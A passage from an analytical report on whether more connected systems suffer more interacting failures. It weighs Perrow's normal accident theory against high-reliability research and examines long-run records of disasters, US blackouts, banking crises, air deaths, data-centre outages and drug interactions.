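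Perrow concluded that normal accidents become more likely as systems grow more complex, and that safety features add to the complexity because each brings valves, wires and signals that can fail or mislead people. Backups can also make people overconfident. Managers approved the space shuttle Challenger's fatal launch in cold weather in 1986 partly because each booster joint had two rubber seals. They trusted the second seal to hold if the first failed, but the first seal's failure led the second to fail too.

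In an invented example, a pump fails 100 times in every 10,000 times that operators need it. If a second pump fails as often but independently, both fail together only once. If a tenth of each pump's failures come from a common cause that disables both, they fail together about 11 times. The second pump still prevents 89 accidents, so it is worth having unless it causes more than 89 new ones. Perrow showed that safety devices can make a system more dangerous, but he did not show that they usually do.

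### Organisations with very few accidents

In the 1980s, Todd La Porte, Gene Rochlin and Karlene Roberts at Berkeley began to study organisations that seemed to keep complex systems safe, which Perrow thought impossible. They chose American air traffic control, a Californian company's power grid and later its nuclear plant, and flight operations on two aircraft carriers. In *Working in Practice But Not in Theory* (1991), La Porte and Consolini argued that these organisations were far more reliable than existing theories of organisation predicted.

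An aircraft carrier launches and lands jets on a short, moving deck, close to fuel and bombs, and almost its whole crew changes about every forty months. In *The Self-Designing High-Reliability Organization*, Rochlin, La Porte and Roberts (1987) found that even the most junior sailor on deck had a duty to stop flight operations if they saw a danger, and that officers did not punish false alarms. As many as a dozen people listened in while crews set the gear that stops each landing jet, and they reacted at once to anything unusual. Many sailors could do jobs besides their own. The crew trained constantly and adopted new equipment only once it was proven, so they still set some safety-critical gear by hand.

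This also answered Perrow's point about control. The ship had a strict hierarchy on paper, but when events moved quickly, authority passed to whoever was closest to them. By April 1987 the carrier Enterprise had recorded 250,000 landings, which required about a million gear settings, and there was no record of an aircraft lost because of a wrong setting.

The psychologist Karl Weick and the management researcher Kathleen Sutcliffe later reduced the school's findings to five habits, which the blog post *High reliability organizations* (2019) summarises. People in high-reliability organisations look for small signs of failure, resist simple explanations, pay close attention to daily operations, prepare to recover from surprises, and defer to whoever knows most. NASA managers failed to resist a simple explanation before the loss of the shuttle Columbia in 2003, when they treated a strike by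 falling foam as another case of harmless debris.

The researchers had some evidence that the practices mattered. When the navy cut one carrier's preparation by two weeks to save money, the crew had to finish training during a difficult exercise, and the risks were visibly higher. But the million settings are a narrow measure of safety, because they leave out a fire on the Enterprise in 1969. Exhaust from an engine starter heated a rocket until it exploded and set off other weapons, killing more than two dozen sailors.

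The school also chose organisations to study because they had done well, which makes it hard to know which of their habits help. Roberts, looking back in *Organizing for Reliability*, describes a gun crew whose drill still included a man to hold the horses long after the horses had gone, and suggests that reliable organisations probably keep outdated practices too. The label can also change after an accident. In 2001 the American submarine Greeneville struck a Japanese fishing vessel, and an article published by APSF (2003), a foundation for anaesthesia patient safety, said the submarine's culture had gone from high to low reliability within hours. If an organisation stops counting as highly reliable when it has an accident, no accident can count against the theory.

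### Sagan's study of nuclear near misses

The political scientist Scott Sagan compared the two theories in *The Limits of Safety* (1993), using formerly secret records about American nuclear weapons. This was a hard test for Perrow's theory, because good organisation should have been especially likely to prevent dangerous failures there. Leaders badly wanted to avoid an accidental war and could afford many backups, and their crews were disciplined and trained constantly.

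Sagan found many close calls. During the Cuban missile crisis of October 1962, a guard at a base in Duluth, Minnesota, shot at a figure climbing the fence, probably a bear, and raised the sabotage alarm. At an airfield in Wisconsin, faulty wiring turned the alarm into an order for nuclear-armed fighters to take off, and an officer drove towards the runway to stop them. Three days later, a radar station in New Jersey falsely reported a missile flying from Cuba towards Florida. An operator had been running a training tape of such an attack when a satellite came over the horizon.

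The clearest case of a backup adding an interaction came in January 1968. A bomber carrying four hydrogen bombs was circling near the early-warning radar at Thule in Greenland so that, if the radar went silent, its crew could report whether the Soviet Union had attacked. The cabin caught fire and the plane crashed a few miles from the base. The conventional explosives in the bombs went off, but there was no nuclear explosion. If there had been, or if the plane had hit the radar, commanders could have mistaken the accident for a Soviet attack.

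Sagan concluded that Perrow's theory fitted the record better. He added that the commands that ran the weapons had their own interests to protect, so they often failed to learn from errors or drew the wrong lessons. La Porte objected that the Berkeley group had never claimed that good organisation prevents all accidents.

There has still never been an accidental nuclear explosion or an accidental nuclear war. Leveson, Dulac and colleagues note in *Moving Beyond Normal Accidents and High Reliability Organizations* (2009) that each side can claim this record as support, because readers can take the near misses as proof of luck or of strong defences. There have been too few close calls to decide between the two. If there were twenty independent close calls, each with a 14% chance of ending in disaster, all twenty would still end safely about one time in twenty. Sagan's evidence about learning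 is stronger, because the records show what people did after each error.

### Wildavsky's case for trial and error

The political scientist Aaron Wildavsky thought that people put too much effort into preventing accidents. In *Searching for Safety* (1988), he argued that nobody can know which of many imaginable dangers will turn out to be real, and that precautions against all of them cost money and delay technologies that would reduce other risks. He thought it was usually safer to try things on a small scale, correct the errors, and build up wealth, knowledge and spare capacity, which help against unexpected dangers. His main evidence was that richer people and richer countries are generally healthier. This is true, but the correlation overstates the effect of wealth, because healthy people also find it easier to earn money.

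The philosopher Robert Goodin had already argued that people can learn by trial and error only if the errors are small and they can recognise and correct them quickly. Wildavsky accepted that prevention is better when people know what is likely to go wrong and how to stop it, but Goodin's conditions matter most when people lack that knowledge. CrowdStrike's later practice of sending each update to a small group first fits these conditions well, but CFCs were already in the stratosphere when chemists found the error. The Berkeley researchers also doubted that the organisations they studied could rely on trial and error, because one serious error might leave no chance to try again.

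Connection makes Goodin's conditions harder to meet. A trial is small only if its effects stay in one place, but a change to one part of a national network, such as the router in Arkansas, can affect the whole network. Wildavsky's argument therefore works best for the nearly separable systems that Simon described.

### Objections to both theories

The sociologist Andrew Hopkins, in *The limits of normal accident theory* (1999), objected that Perrow's theory covers very few accidents and that its terms are too vague for anyone to tell which ones. Perrow conceded much of the first point. He blamed three of the best-known disasters of the 1980s (the gas leak at Bhopal, the explosion at Chernobyl and the loss of Challenger) on large, avoidable mistakes and did not count them as system accidents. The second point is also fair, because Rochlin and colleagues had listed Bhopal and Chernobyl as accidents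 that met Perrow's criteria.

Hopkins argued in *Was Three Mile Island a 'Normal Accident'?* (2001) that even Perrow's main example was an ordinary failure of management. In September 1977, the type of valve that later failed at Three Mile Island had stuck open at the Davis-Besse plant in Ohio, and operators there had also cut back the emergency water. The core escaped damage because the plant was running at only 9% of capacity. Engineers at the company that built both reactors wrote memos urging it to warn its other customers, but the memos moved slowly between departments, and the company sent the warning only after the Three Mile Island accident.

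Perrow answered that warnings stand out only in hindsight. American nuclear plants sent their regulator about 2,000 reports of significant events every year, and operators would have had to recall the right one while unsure what kind of accident they faced. Hopkins's argument is more convincing, because the engineers had identified this particular danger beforehand. But the volume of reports helps explain why organisations can have the right information and still fail to learn from it.

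Leveson, an engineer who studies the safety of complex systems, and her colleagues objected to the chart. Nuclear weapons and aircraft are in its most dangerous corner but have had few accidents for their type, while mining and oil refining, which Leveson's group places lower on it, have had many. They argue that Perrow compared systems with very different hazards and treated all systems within an industry as equally complex, although engineers can choose simpler or looser designs. The Iberian blackout also fits the chart badly, because it was a clear case of interaction in a power grid, and Perrow classed power grids as mostly linear. Perrow had admitted in a footnote that knowing how often each system had accidents might have influenced where he placed it on the chart.

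Measuring complexity and coupling without looking at the accidents would solve that problem. Frederick Wolf and Eli Berniker tried this for the petroleum industry in 1999, and Perrow cites their results as support. However, their study compares plants with one another, so it is not evidence of a trend over time.

Leveson's group also thinks Perrow's definition of an accident is too narrow, because it requires something to fail. In 1999 the Mars Polar Lander crashed although all its parts worked as specified. Its legs produced a brief signal as they unfolded, and its software registered this as a landing and shut down the engines too early. If such cases count, interactions cause more accidents than Hopkins's objection suggests, but fewer of them are inevitable, because engineers could design many of them out.

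Leveson and colleagues also criticise the reliability school. They argue that air traffic control is safe largely because its designers made it loosely coupled, with separate sectors and wide gaps between aircraft. Its technology had also changed little in thirty years. A sailor can safely stop a landing on a carrier because the sky around it is nearly empty, but pilots who broke off landings at busy airports have come close to planes taking off on crossing runways. These organisations may therefore have stayed safe partly because they added few new connections, in which case their record is weak evidence about organisations that add many. Hospitals, where treatments change constantly, have tried to copy their practices, but *Safety III* reports only limited progress against preventable harm to patients since 1999.

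### Whether learning keeps up with new connections

The dispute matters for the frequency of harmful interactions because of one question: do people learn from failures faster than they add new connections? A simple model makes this more precise. Suppose that A new dangerous combinations enter a system each year, and that each causes k accidents on average before people remove it. Suppose also that a fraction q of the repairs create another dangerous combination. Each original combination then leads to 1 + q + q² + ... = 1/(1 − q) combinations in all, so in the long run:

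accidents a year = A × k / (1 − q)

The figures below are invented.

| | A | k | q | Accidents a year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| People fix each combination after its first accident | 20 | 1 | 0 | 20 |
| They find three-quarters of them through near misses and tests | 20 | 0.25 | 0 | 5 |
| They miss the lesson of half the accidents | 20 | 2 | 0 | 40 |
| They fix each after one accident, but a fifth of repairs backfire | 20 | 1 | 0.2 | 25 |
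| They find three-quarters early, but add ten times as many | 200 | 0.25 | 0 | 50 |

The amount of use doesn't appear in the formula. Heavier use exposes each combination sooner, but people still remove it after the same number of accidents. If use doubles and nothing else changes, the number of accidents stays the same and the rate per use halves.

Most of the dispute concerns these three quantities. Perrow thought that k cannot fall far where operators cannot understand what is happening, and that safety devices raise q. The Berkeley school found organisations with a low k, and Sagan found reasons why k stays high even when leaders care about safety. Leveson mainly advises reducing A through simpler designs. The Nautilus Institute's *An engineering perspective on avoiding inadvertent nuclear war* applies similar reasoning to the control of nuclear weapons, and argues against using AI there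 because engineers cannot yet give enough assurance that it is safe.

The model leaves out lag, which can make a newly connected system look safer than it is. It also assumes that people survive each accident and can repair its cause, a limitation it shares with Wildavsky's argument.

Perrow's own forecasts were more complicated than many readers assume. AHRQ PSNet's *Normal Accidents*, a summary from an American health agency, describes the theory as implying that major accidents become more probable over time whatever people do. In 1981 Perrow counted at least sixteen serious accidents or near accidents at American nuclear plants before Three Mile Island, and expected about sixteen more in the next five years. The plants had accumulated roughly 500 years of operation in the earlier period and would add about 400 in those five years, so the forecast was closer to a steady rate than a steep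 rise. By 2001 Perrow thought that almost all the systems that began as complex and tightly coupled had become simpler or more loosely coupled with experience, but still expected more chemical and nuclear accidents because companies were building more and larger plants and running them harder.

The Berkeley school's findings imply that accident rates stay low while an organisation keeps up its training and spare capacity, and rise when it cuts them. Wildavsky would expect rates to fall as people grow richer and correct their early errors. Leveson expects interaction accidents to become more likely as systems grow more complex, unless designers control the interactions. One of her concerns in *System safety* (2018) is that technology now changes so fast that people have less chance to learn from experience.

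A falling accident rate in an old and stable system, such as commercial aviation, fits all of these views. The views differ more about what happens after people add many new connections. Perrow's theory implies that interaction accidents will rise even in well-run organisations, then decline if engineers loosen the coupling between the system's parts. If the Berkeley school is right, the rise should be small wherever crews have had time to practise with the new equipment.

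## Long-run records of disasters, blackouts, crises and outages

Perrow expected more accidents as companies built larger and more complex plants, while the Berkeley researchers expected good organisations to prevent most of them. Decades of records should help decide between these views. Researchers, regulators and companies have counted disasters, blackouts, banking crises, aviation deaths and computer outages, and one of these records goes back to 1880. Some of the figures rise and others fall, partly because some are raw counts and others are rates with different denominators.

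### Fifty years of shocks in 175 countries

*The dynamics of polycrisis*, from the Stockholm Resilience Centre, summarises the broadest count, a 2025 study by Louis Delannoy and colleagues. A polycrisis is a set of crises in different systems that together do more harm than each would alone, which is close to what this report means by an interaction. The researchers counted shocks, or sudden events with noticeable effects, in 175 countries from 1970 to 2019. They chose shocks over crises because it is hard to say when a crisis begins or how large it is.

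They sorted the shocks into six kinds: climatic, geophysical, ecological, economic, technological and conflict. They took most of the disasters from EM-DAT, an international database that includes an event if at least ten people died, at least a hundred were affected, or the authorities declared an emergency or asked for international help. Technological disasters include plane and train crashes, factory explosions, chemical spills and collapsed buildings. The yearly numbers below are approximate, and the last column divides them by world population.

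| | Technological disasters a year | Per billion people |
|---|---|---|
| 1970s | 25 | 6 |
| 1985–2000 | 150 | 27 |
| 2000–2006 | 300 | 47 |
| 2010s | 200 | 27 |

EM-DAT lists eight times as many disasters for the 2010s as for the 1970s, but most of that rise came in a single jump in the early 1980s. Better recording is a more likely explanation for the jump than new technology, since it is hard to think of a technological change that would make accidents six times as common within about five years. EM-DAT began only in 1988, so its staff had to reconstruct earlier years from old reports, and small accidents in poor countries often left no reports. The number of disasters per person did not change between the second period and the last.

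Climatic shocks rose until the early 2000s and then levelled off at about 300 a year. Economic shocks peaked in the 1990s at about 110 a year, mostly because of currency crises.

Delannoy's team checked whether shocks had begun to occur together by counting every pair of shock types that a country had in the same year. A country with a flood, an epidemic and a currency crisis in 1991 would add three pairs. The team then divided the total by the number of pairs there would be if every country had every type of shock every year. The resulting share rose from 1970 to 2000. It reached nearly 1.75% in Asia and peaked at between 0.5% and 1% in the other regions. After 2000 it fell in most regions and levelled off in the Middle East and Africa.

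The team concluded that its results challenge the common assumption that shocks are steadily becoming more numerous and entangled. The earlier rise is also weak evidence for that assumption, because unrelated events sometimes occur in the same year. Suppose floods and factory fires are unrelated, and each appears in a country's record in 10% of years. Both will appear in about 1% of years. If better reporting doubles the recorded frequency of each, both will appear in about 4% of years. Doubling the number of recorded shocks therefore roughly quadruples the number of recorded pairs, even though the shocks are unrelated.

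The researchers counted pairs but did not compare the counts with what chance would produce. Many of the most common pairs were made up of events that were common on their own. Terrorist attacks, the most frequent type of shock in the data, appeared in all of the top three. Among pairs without a terrorist attack, the most common was a flood and a currency crisis, and few economists would expect one of these to cause the other very often.

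Delannoy and colleagues acknowledge most of these limits. They write that two shocks happening in the same country and year does not show that one caused the other, and they think more systematic reporting may explain why co-occurrence stopped rising after 2000. They left out deaths and costs because the datasets measured these inconsistently, so a train crash that killed ten people counts as much as an earthquake that killed a hundred thousand. They also warn that rich countries report disasters more fully than poor ones, and that the data may count a cross-border flood once for each country.

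Co-occurrence did not rise after 2000, the period with the best reporting, although finance and communications became more closely linked. This is mild evidence against the view that connection makes shocks coincide more often. It would be stronger if the food production data did not end in 2013, which leaves fewer possible pairs after that year. The method also misses harm that crosses borders, such as the hard disk shortage that floods in Thailand caused elsewhere, because it only pairs events in the same country. The list of technological disasters has no category for power cuts or software failures, which most people who worry about connection have in mind.

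### Large blackouts in the United States

Hines, Apt and Talukdar (2009), in *Large Blackouts in North America*, examined the reports that American utilities sent between 1984 and 2006 to NERC, which oversees the reliability of the North American grid. They merged 933 reports into 856 events, because several utilities often reported the same event. They then removed events that had not interrupted anyone's supply or had no recorded size, which left 547 blackouts.

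The grid grew over this period, so a blackout of a given size affected a smaller share of it in later years. Each blackout was therefore scaled to the demand or population of the year 2000, so that a loss of 300 megawatts in 1984 counts as 498. The next table gives the median number of blackouts a year after this adjustment. It leaves out 1998 because most of that year's records are missing.

| Blackouts counted | 1984–1995 | 1996–2006 |
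|---|---|---|
| At least 50,000 customers | 11 | 23 |
| At least 300 megawatts | 11 | 17 |
| At least 300 megawatts, without hurricanes, ice storms, tornadoes and earthquakes | 9 | 13 |
| At least 500 megawatts | 8 | 12 |

The count in the first row doubles, but utilities had probably become more willing to report small weather-related blackouts. Large blackouts are harder to leave out, and the rows with stricter limits rise by only about half. Comparing small events with large ones is a useful test for reporting bias in any disaster record, and here it suggests that about half of the increase came from better reporting. The rest may be real, although one of the engineers' two statistical tests could not rule out chance after they excluded natural disasters. They concluded only that large blackouts had not become less frequent, despite more than twenty years of improvements in computers and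 control equipment.

Even very large events can be left out when records are incomplete. Hines and colleagues later pointed out that their list of the fifteen largest blackouts omits the 1998 ice storm because NERC's record of it did not include its size.

Blackouts were also 3.9 times as frequent between 3 and 7 p.m. as between 11 p.m. and 2 a.m. Grids carry more power and have less spare capacity in the afternoon, so Perrow would expect more blackouts then. Storms are also more common in the afternoon, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of a heavily loaded grid.

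NERC's recent reports use other measures, so they do not continue this series. NERC's *Grid Reliable and Resilient in 2024; However, Emerging Risks Create New Challenges* (2025) found that transmission equipment outages were becoming shorter and less severe. A year later, according to the American Public Power Association (2026), NERC reported further improvements in 2025, but also a smaller margin for error and more potential for serious events.

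Power stations performed less well than power lines. Utility Dive (2026) reports that breakdowns made 9.2% of generating capacity unavailable in 2025, a share that had rarely exceeded 8% in the past. Coal and gas plants caused most of the increase, and most large coal units are over forty years old. A worn-out boiler is a simple failure, but when many fail, operators have less spare capacity to stop other failures from spreading. NERC's two findings are compatible because ordinary performance can improve while the reserves against an unusual combination of failures shrink.

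### Banking crises since 1880

In 2001 Michael Bordo, Barry Eichengreen and colleagues asked whether financial crises had become more common since the nineteenth century. They calculated the percentage chance that a crisis would begin in a given year in any one of 21 countries. A 5% rate means that a typical country has a crisis about once in twenty years. They also identified "twin" crises, in which a country's banks and currency got into trouble at about the same time.

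| | Banking crises, including twins | Twin crises | All crises, including currency crises | Twins as a share of all crises |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1880–1913 | 3.7% | 1.4% | 4.9% | 28% |
| 1919–1939 | 8.9% | 4.0% | 13.2% | 31% |
| 1945–1971 | 0.2% | 0.2% | 7.0% | 3% |
| 1973–1997 | 4.5% | 2.5% | 9.7% | 26% |

Whether crises have become more frequent depends on the starting point. Banking crises were more than twenty times as common after 1973 as in the years after the Second World War, but only slightly more common than before 1914 and half as common as between the wars. Bordo and colleagues found little evidence that crises had become longer or more costly.

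The low rate of crises after 1945 gives some support to the idea that financial connections spread crises, because governments then restricted moving money across borders. But they also regulated domestic banks strictly, and the series does not show how much each policy contributed. The years between the wars are hard to reconcile with any simple theory of connection, since countries cut many of their financial and trade links in the 1930s and still had more crises than in any other period.

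Twin crises, in which a banking crisis and a currency crisis coincide, are the closest this section comes to a count of interactions. After 1973, a banking crisis began in 4.5% of country-years and a currency crisis in 7.7%. If the two were unrelated, they would coincide in about 0.35% of country-years, or about 1% if crises that begin a year apart also count. The actual figure was 2.5%. In a 1999 study, Graciela Kaminsky and Carmen Reinhart found that trouble in the banks usually came first, and that the fall of the currency then made it worse. Many banks had borrowed in dollars, so each fall increased what they owed in local money. Common causes, such as a recession, also explain some of the overlap. The share of crises that were twins was about the same after 1973 as before 1914, so on this evidence interactions had not become a larger part of the problem.

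Economists Luc Laeven and Fabián Valencia began a database of systemic banking crises at the International Monetary Fund that covers most of the world's countries. It lists 151 crises between 1970 and 2017, or about three a year. The crises come in clusters, with 22 beginning in 2008 alone and only a handful between 2012 and 2017. A broader database that Thanh Cong Nguyen, Vítor Castro and Justine Wood published in 2022 also lists 151 systemic banking crises.

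The 2008 financial crisis could arguably count as 22 crises or as one. A depositor in Iceland or Ireland may reasonably count each country's crisis separately. But banks in all these countries had bought similar assets and borrowed from one another, so someone studying how failures spread would count a single, very large event. Counting by country makes crises look frequent around 2008, while counting one event makes 2008 a new worst case in an otherwise quiet decade.

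Economists also disagree about which episodes were crises. In 2021 Matthew Baron, Emil Verner and Wei Xiong used falls in the value of bank shares to check the standard lists back to 1870. They found crises that earlier researchers had missed and removed others that they saw little evidence for. Crises in which banks lost most of their capital without a run are harder to find in old newspapers than those with queues outside banks.

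### Deaths in air travel

In 2024, Arnold Barnett and Jan Reig Torra of the Massachusetts Institute of Technology calculated the chance that a passenger boarding a commercial flight will die on it. MIT News reports their worldwide results in *Study*.

| | One death for every |
|---|---|
| 1968–1977 | 350,000 boardings |
| 1978–1987 | 750,000 boardings |
| 1988–1997 | 1.3 million boardings |
| 1998–2007 | 2.7 million boardings |
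| 2008–2017 | 7.9 million boardings |
| 2018–2022 | 13.7 million boardings |

The risk fell to about a thirty-ninth of its earlier level. This is the strongest result in any of the five series, because a fatal airliner crash is hard to hide and the rate uses the denominator that matters to passengers. Barnett thinks collision-avoidance equipment, training and the work of safety agencies all contributed, but the research did not test these explanations. The gains are uneven, and in 2018–2022 the risk was 36.5 times as high in the countries with the weakest records as in those with the best.

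Airline accidents of all kinds have fallen less than fatal ones. IATA (2026), the airlines' trade association, counted 51 accidents in 38.7 million flights in 2025, or 1.32 per million, almost the same as the ten-year average of 1.31 in its full tables. AviationPros' *IATA Safety Report Highlights Airport Infrastructure And Ground Handling Risks* reports one fatal accident for every 3.5 million flights in 2012–2016 and one for every 5.6 million in 2021–2025.

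Airlines and air traffic controllers linked their computer systems much more closely over these fifty years, so the series shows that more connection does not have to mean more deaths. However, it covers only deaths from accidents and attacks. It leaves out the ground stop of November 2026, which cancelled thousands of flights, and the spread of Covid-19 on planes, a much larger harm that depends directly on connection. Barnett and Reig Torra estimated separately that people who caught Covid-19 on planes, and those they went on to infect, accounted for about 4,760 deaths worldwide between March 2020 and December 2022. With roughly 16 billion boardings in 2018–2022, a risk of one in 13.7 million means about 1,200 deaths from crashes and attacks. If these estimates are about right, the spread of Covid-19 on planes led to about four times as many deaths as accidents and attacks, mostly among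 people who had not been on the flights.

### Outages of data centres and the internet

The main long series on data-centre outages comes from the Uptime Institute, a company that certifies data centres and sells advice and training on preventing outages. It therefore has a commercial interest in the subject, but no obvious reason to report that outages are becoming rarer. Its *Annual outage analysis 2026* (Donnellan, Lawrence and Weinschenk, 2026) gives figures for how many operators said they had had an outage with some impact in the previous three years.

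| | 2020 | 2021 | 2022 | 2023 | 2024 | 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Operators with an outage in the past three years | 74% | 69% | 60% | 55% | 53% | 50% |
| Publicly reported outages that year | 118 | 109 | 111 | 110 | 119 | 122 |

The share of operators with an outage fell by a third, though more slowly in recent years. The number of publicly reported outages barely changed while the industry grew. Both rows are consistent with a falling rate, but each has weaknesses. The survey does not follow the same operators from year to year, and it counts an operator with fifty sites the same as an operator with one. The company rates the accuracy of its public count as "poor". That count rose from 27 in 2016 to 165 in 2019 as more outages reached the news and social media. Staff then stopped recording the smallest outages, so the earlier years are not comparable with later ones.

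The evidence on severity is mixed. About one in ten operators who had an outage in 2025 called their worst one serious or severe, about the same as the year before. Among public outages, the share in the most severe category fell by five percentage points to 7%, while the share in the second most severe category rose by eight. The analysts also write that outages are becoming more expensive, mainly because more businesses depend on each data centre, an effect that connection could well have. But the share costing more than $100,000 rose only from 54% to 57%, and fewer than a hundred operators answered the question in either year, so the increase could easily be due to chance.

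Cloudflare, which sells security and delivery services to websites, tracks internet disruptions that affect whole countries or large networks, most recently in *What Took the Internet Offline in Q3 2026* (2026). *Cloudflare records 49 global internet disruptions in Q3* (Lagonsin, 2026) reports that governments ordered 19 of the 49 and power failures caused 14. Officials in Iraq ordered 18 shutdowns during school examinations. *Cloudflare reports sharp global fall in shutdowns, outages* (Williams, 2026) found only one government shutdown in the last quarter of 2025. Examination timetables change the total so much that it is weak evidence about technology.

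The quarterly summaries of Internet disruptions began only in 2022 (Belson, 2023, *Q3 2023 Internet disruption summary*), so they cannot yet show a long-term trend. They do clearly show that networks depend on electricity. Excluding government shutdowns, power failures caused almost half of the disruptions from July to September 2026. In Honduras, a power failure at one site where networks connect disrupted at least 11 major providers and cut the country's web traffic by 63% for about three hours. This is a common cause, a single fault that affects many systems at once, like the satellite failure that stopped American pagers from working in 1998.

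### The results side by side

The last column of the next table shows which version of the claim each result bears on: the number of harmful interactions, their rate, their share of all failures, or the size of the worst case. Most of the results concern failures in general, so they are only indirect evidence about the claim.

| Record | Divided by | Result | Version of the claim |
|---|---|---|---|
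| Technological disasters, 1970–2019 | Nothing | Rose until about 2006, then fell | Number |
| Different shocks in one country and year, 1970–2019 | All possible pairs | Rose until 2000, then level or falling | Rate, but of coincidences |
| Large US blackouts, 1984–2006 | Nothing, but sizes adjusted for demand | Rose by about half | Number |
| Largest US blackouts | Population | No clear trend | Worst case |
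| Banking crises, 1880–1997 | Country-years | High between the wars, very low after 1945, then near the level before 1914 | Rate |
| Twin crises, 1880–1997 | All financial crises | About the same after 1973 as before 1914 | Share |
| Air deaths, 1968–2022 | Boardings | Fell by 97% | Rate |
| Operators with data-centre outages, 2020–2025 | Operators surveyed | Fell by a third | Rate |
| Public data-centre outages, 2020–2025 | Nothing | Level | Number |
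| Internet disruptions since 2022 | Nothing | Too short and erratic to judge | Number |

The rates give little support to the claim that greater connection makes interacting side effects more frequent. Two of them fell, and the rate of banking crises was only slightly higher after 1973 than a century earlier. The counts are less reassuring because they rose, although better reporting explains part of each rise. The risk of flying is a rate and the number of blackouts is a count, so comparing them doesn't show that airlines learned and grid operators did not. Airlines would look worse if measured by a count, and grids would look better if measured by a rate.

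### Why a few events dominate the totals

The sizes of many disasters have a heavy tail, which means that very large events are rare but still common enough to make up much of the total harm. Hines and colleagues found that American blackouts above about 1,000 megawatts fit a simple formula of this kind, called a power law. With S for a size in megawatts:

share of these blackouts larger than S = (1,000 / S)^1.2

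About 44% of these blackouts exceed 2,000 megawatts, and 6% exceed 10,000. The blackout of August 2003, which cut off about 50 million people in the United States and Canada, reached 57,669 megawatts. By the formula, about 0.8% of large blackouts should be at least that big. The United States had 5.3 large blackouts a year, so one that big should occur there about every 25 years. Engineers often assume instead that sizes follow an exponential distribution, in which the probability of a blackout falls much faster as size increases. With the same average size, only about one large blackout in a billion would be as big as that of 2003.

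If we apply the formula to blackouts of up to 700,000 megawatts, roughly the country's peak demand, the largest tenth of these blackouts account for 56% of all the power lost. Hines and colleagues therefore argue that blackout prevention should give the largest blackouts nearly as much attention as the smaller, more common ones.

A heavy tail also makes changes in the worst cases very hard to detect. The records from 1984 to 2006 contain one blackout as large as that of 2003. If such blackouts happen every 25 years on average, a 23-year period has a 37% chance of containing exactly one. If they happen twice as often, the chance is 29%. The records therefore hardly distinguish the safer grid from one with twice the risk of a catastrophe. To have a good chance of detecting such a doubling with a standard statistical test, researchers would need about seventy of these blackouts, and so more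 than five hundred years of records before the change and as many after it.

The formula has the same problem, because researchers must estimate its exponent from the same few events. Hines and colleagues put the exponent at 1.2, give or take 0.1, and calculated from it that a once-a-century blackout would cut off 186,000 megawatts. An exponent of 1.3 would give about 125,000 megawatts and 1.1 would give about 300,000, more than twice as much, and the records cannot rule out either figure.

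Hines and colleagues could not confirm the widespread suspicion after 2003 that blackouts were getting larger because companies were running the grid closer to its limits. A blackout in 1965 cut power to about 15% of the American population, and the one in 2003 to 17%. Two events 38 years apart cannot show a trend. The Iberian blackout of 2025 cut power to two entire countries, but a single event is equally weak evidence that European grids have become more fragile.

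Air deaths also vary a great deal from year to year. MIT News reports 12 in 2017 and 473 in 2018. In 2025, two crashes accounted for over 77% of deaths on board, according to ITTN's *IATA Figures Show 2025 was a Very Safe Year for Air Transport*, and IATA concludes that risk is increasingly concentrated in rare, severe events. One year's crashes are weak evidence for that. Barnett prefers to compare whole decades. This works better for aviation than for power grids or banks, because an airliner holds only a few hundred people and one crash seldom causes another. A single financial crisis can outweigh decades of progress, which no single air accident can do. The fall in air deaths is therefore good evidence about flying but a poor guide to systems in which one failure can spread to all the other parts.

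### Interactions and simple failures in the same count

None of the five series was designed to count interactions, and most of the records lack the information needed to identify them. NERC's reports describe the largest blackouts in detail but omit the sequence of events for most medium-sized ones. If lightning strikes a line and half a state loses power, a reader often cannot tell whether the lightning did all the damage or set off a cascade.

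Five of the fifteen largest blackouts in the paper by Hines and colleagues involved cascading failures, and these five account for about 54% of the power lost in all fifteen. Hurricanes and winter storms caused most of the others. This suggests that cascades matter a great deal among the worst blackouts, but fifteen cases are too few to show whether their share has grown.

Donnellan and colleagues write that isolated faults now account for a smaller share of data-centre outages, and interactions between systems for a larger one. This may be true, and the company's consultants see many failures that never become public. But its survey asks operators to name one primary cause from a list that includes power, cooling, networks and fire. An operator whose generator failed to start because of a software update would have to choose just one. The published percentages therefore cannot show whether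 interactions have become more common.

A falling total can still set an upper limit on deaths from interactions. Even if interactions caused every air death in 2018–2022, the rate of such deaths has fallen since 1968–1977 as long as interactions caused more than about one in 39 deaths in the earlier period. In 1977 two jumbo jets collided on a runway in Tenerife, killing 583 people. A bomb at another airport had diverted both planes there, fog had hidden them from each other, and two radio messages had blocked each other out. That accident alone probably caused more than one in 39 of the decade's deaths. So the rate of aviation deaths from interactions has almost certainly fallen, although nobody has counted them.

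The same argument fails for the other series. The share of operators with outages fell by only a third, so interactions could easily have increased among the outages that remained. Blackouts did not decline. In 2009 Hines and colleagues urged American regulators to prioritize collecting more detailed data, especially on how much cascading had worsened each blackout.

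## Fields that count interactions directly

Medicine and cloud computing have better records of interactions than power grids do. Pharmacists record the drugs they dispense, and reference books list dangerous pairs, so researchers can count how many people receive one. Cloud companies publish reports on their worst outages, and some are detailed enough to show that two working systems interfered with each other.

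### Drug interactions in Scotland

Many pairs of drugs interact. Ibuprofen, for example, can make the stomach bleed, and warfarin, which prevents blood clots, makes the bleeding harder to stop.

Guthrie, Makubate and colleagues (2015), in *The rising tide of polypharmacy and drug-drug interactions*, counted such pairs in Tayside, a Scottish region with about 310,000 adults. They looked at what pharmacies dispensed to each person in the 84 days up to 31 March 1995 and in the same period of 2010. They counted a potentially serious interaction whenever someone received two drugs that, according to the British National Formulary, the standard prescribing guide, doctors should avoid combining or should combine only with caution and monitoring. They applied the 2010 edition to both years, so warnings added after 1995 could not cause a rise in the count between them.

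The age-adjusted share of adults on five or more drugs rose from 11.4% to 20.8%. The share with at least one potentially serious interaction rose from 5.8% to 13.0%, or to 12.1% after age adjustment. The number of people with four or more such interactions rose from 432 to 3,682.

| Drugs received in 84 days | Adults with a potentially serious interaction, 2010 | Expected if every pair carried the same risk |
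|---|---|---|
| 2–4 | 10.9% | 11% |
| 5–9 | 40.0% | 55% |
| 10–14 | 65.9% | 92% |
| 15 or more | 80.8% | 99% |

The last column is a rough estimate from the pair calculation, using 3, 7, 12 and 16 drugs per person for the four groups and a risk per pair set to match the first group. Exposure rose steeply with the number of drugs, but less steeply than the calculation predicts. Doctors probably avoid some of the dangerous pairs, and many common medicines, such as skin creams, rarely interact with anything.

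About three-quarters of the increase between 1995 and 2010 came from people taking more drugs, and the rest came from a change in which drugs they combined. This split is based on an estimate that if people in 1995 had faced the 2010 risk for the number of drugs they took, about 7.7% of adults would have had an interaction, instead of the actual 5.8%. The estimate assumes that the same proportion of those on one to four drugs took only one in both years. On this measure, prescribers had not become better at avoiding risky pairs, although software that warns of them had spread.

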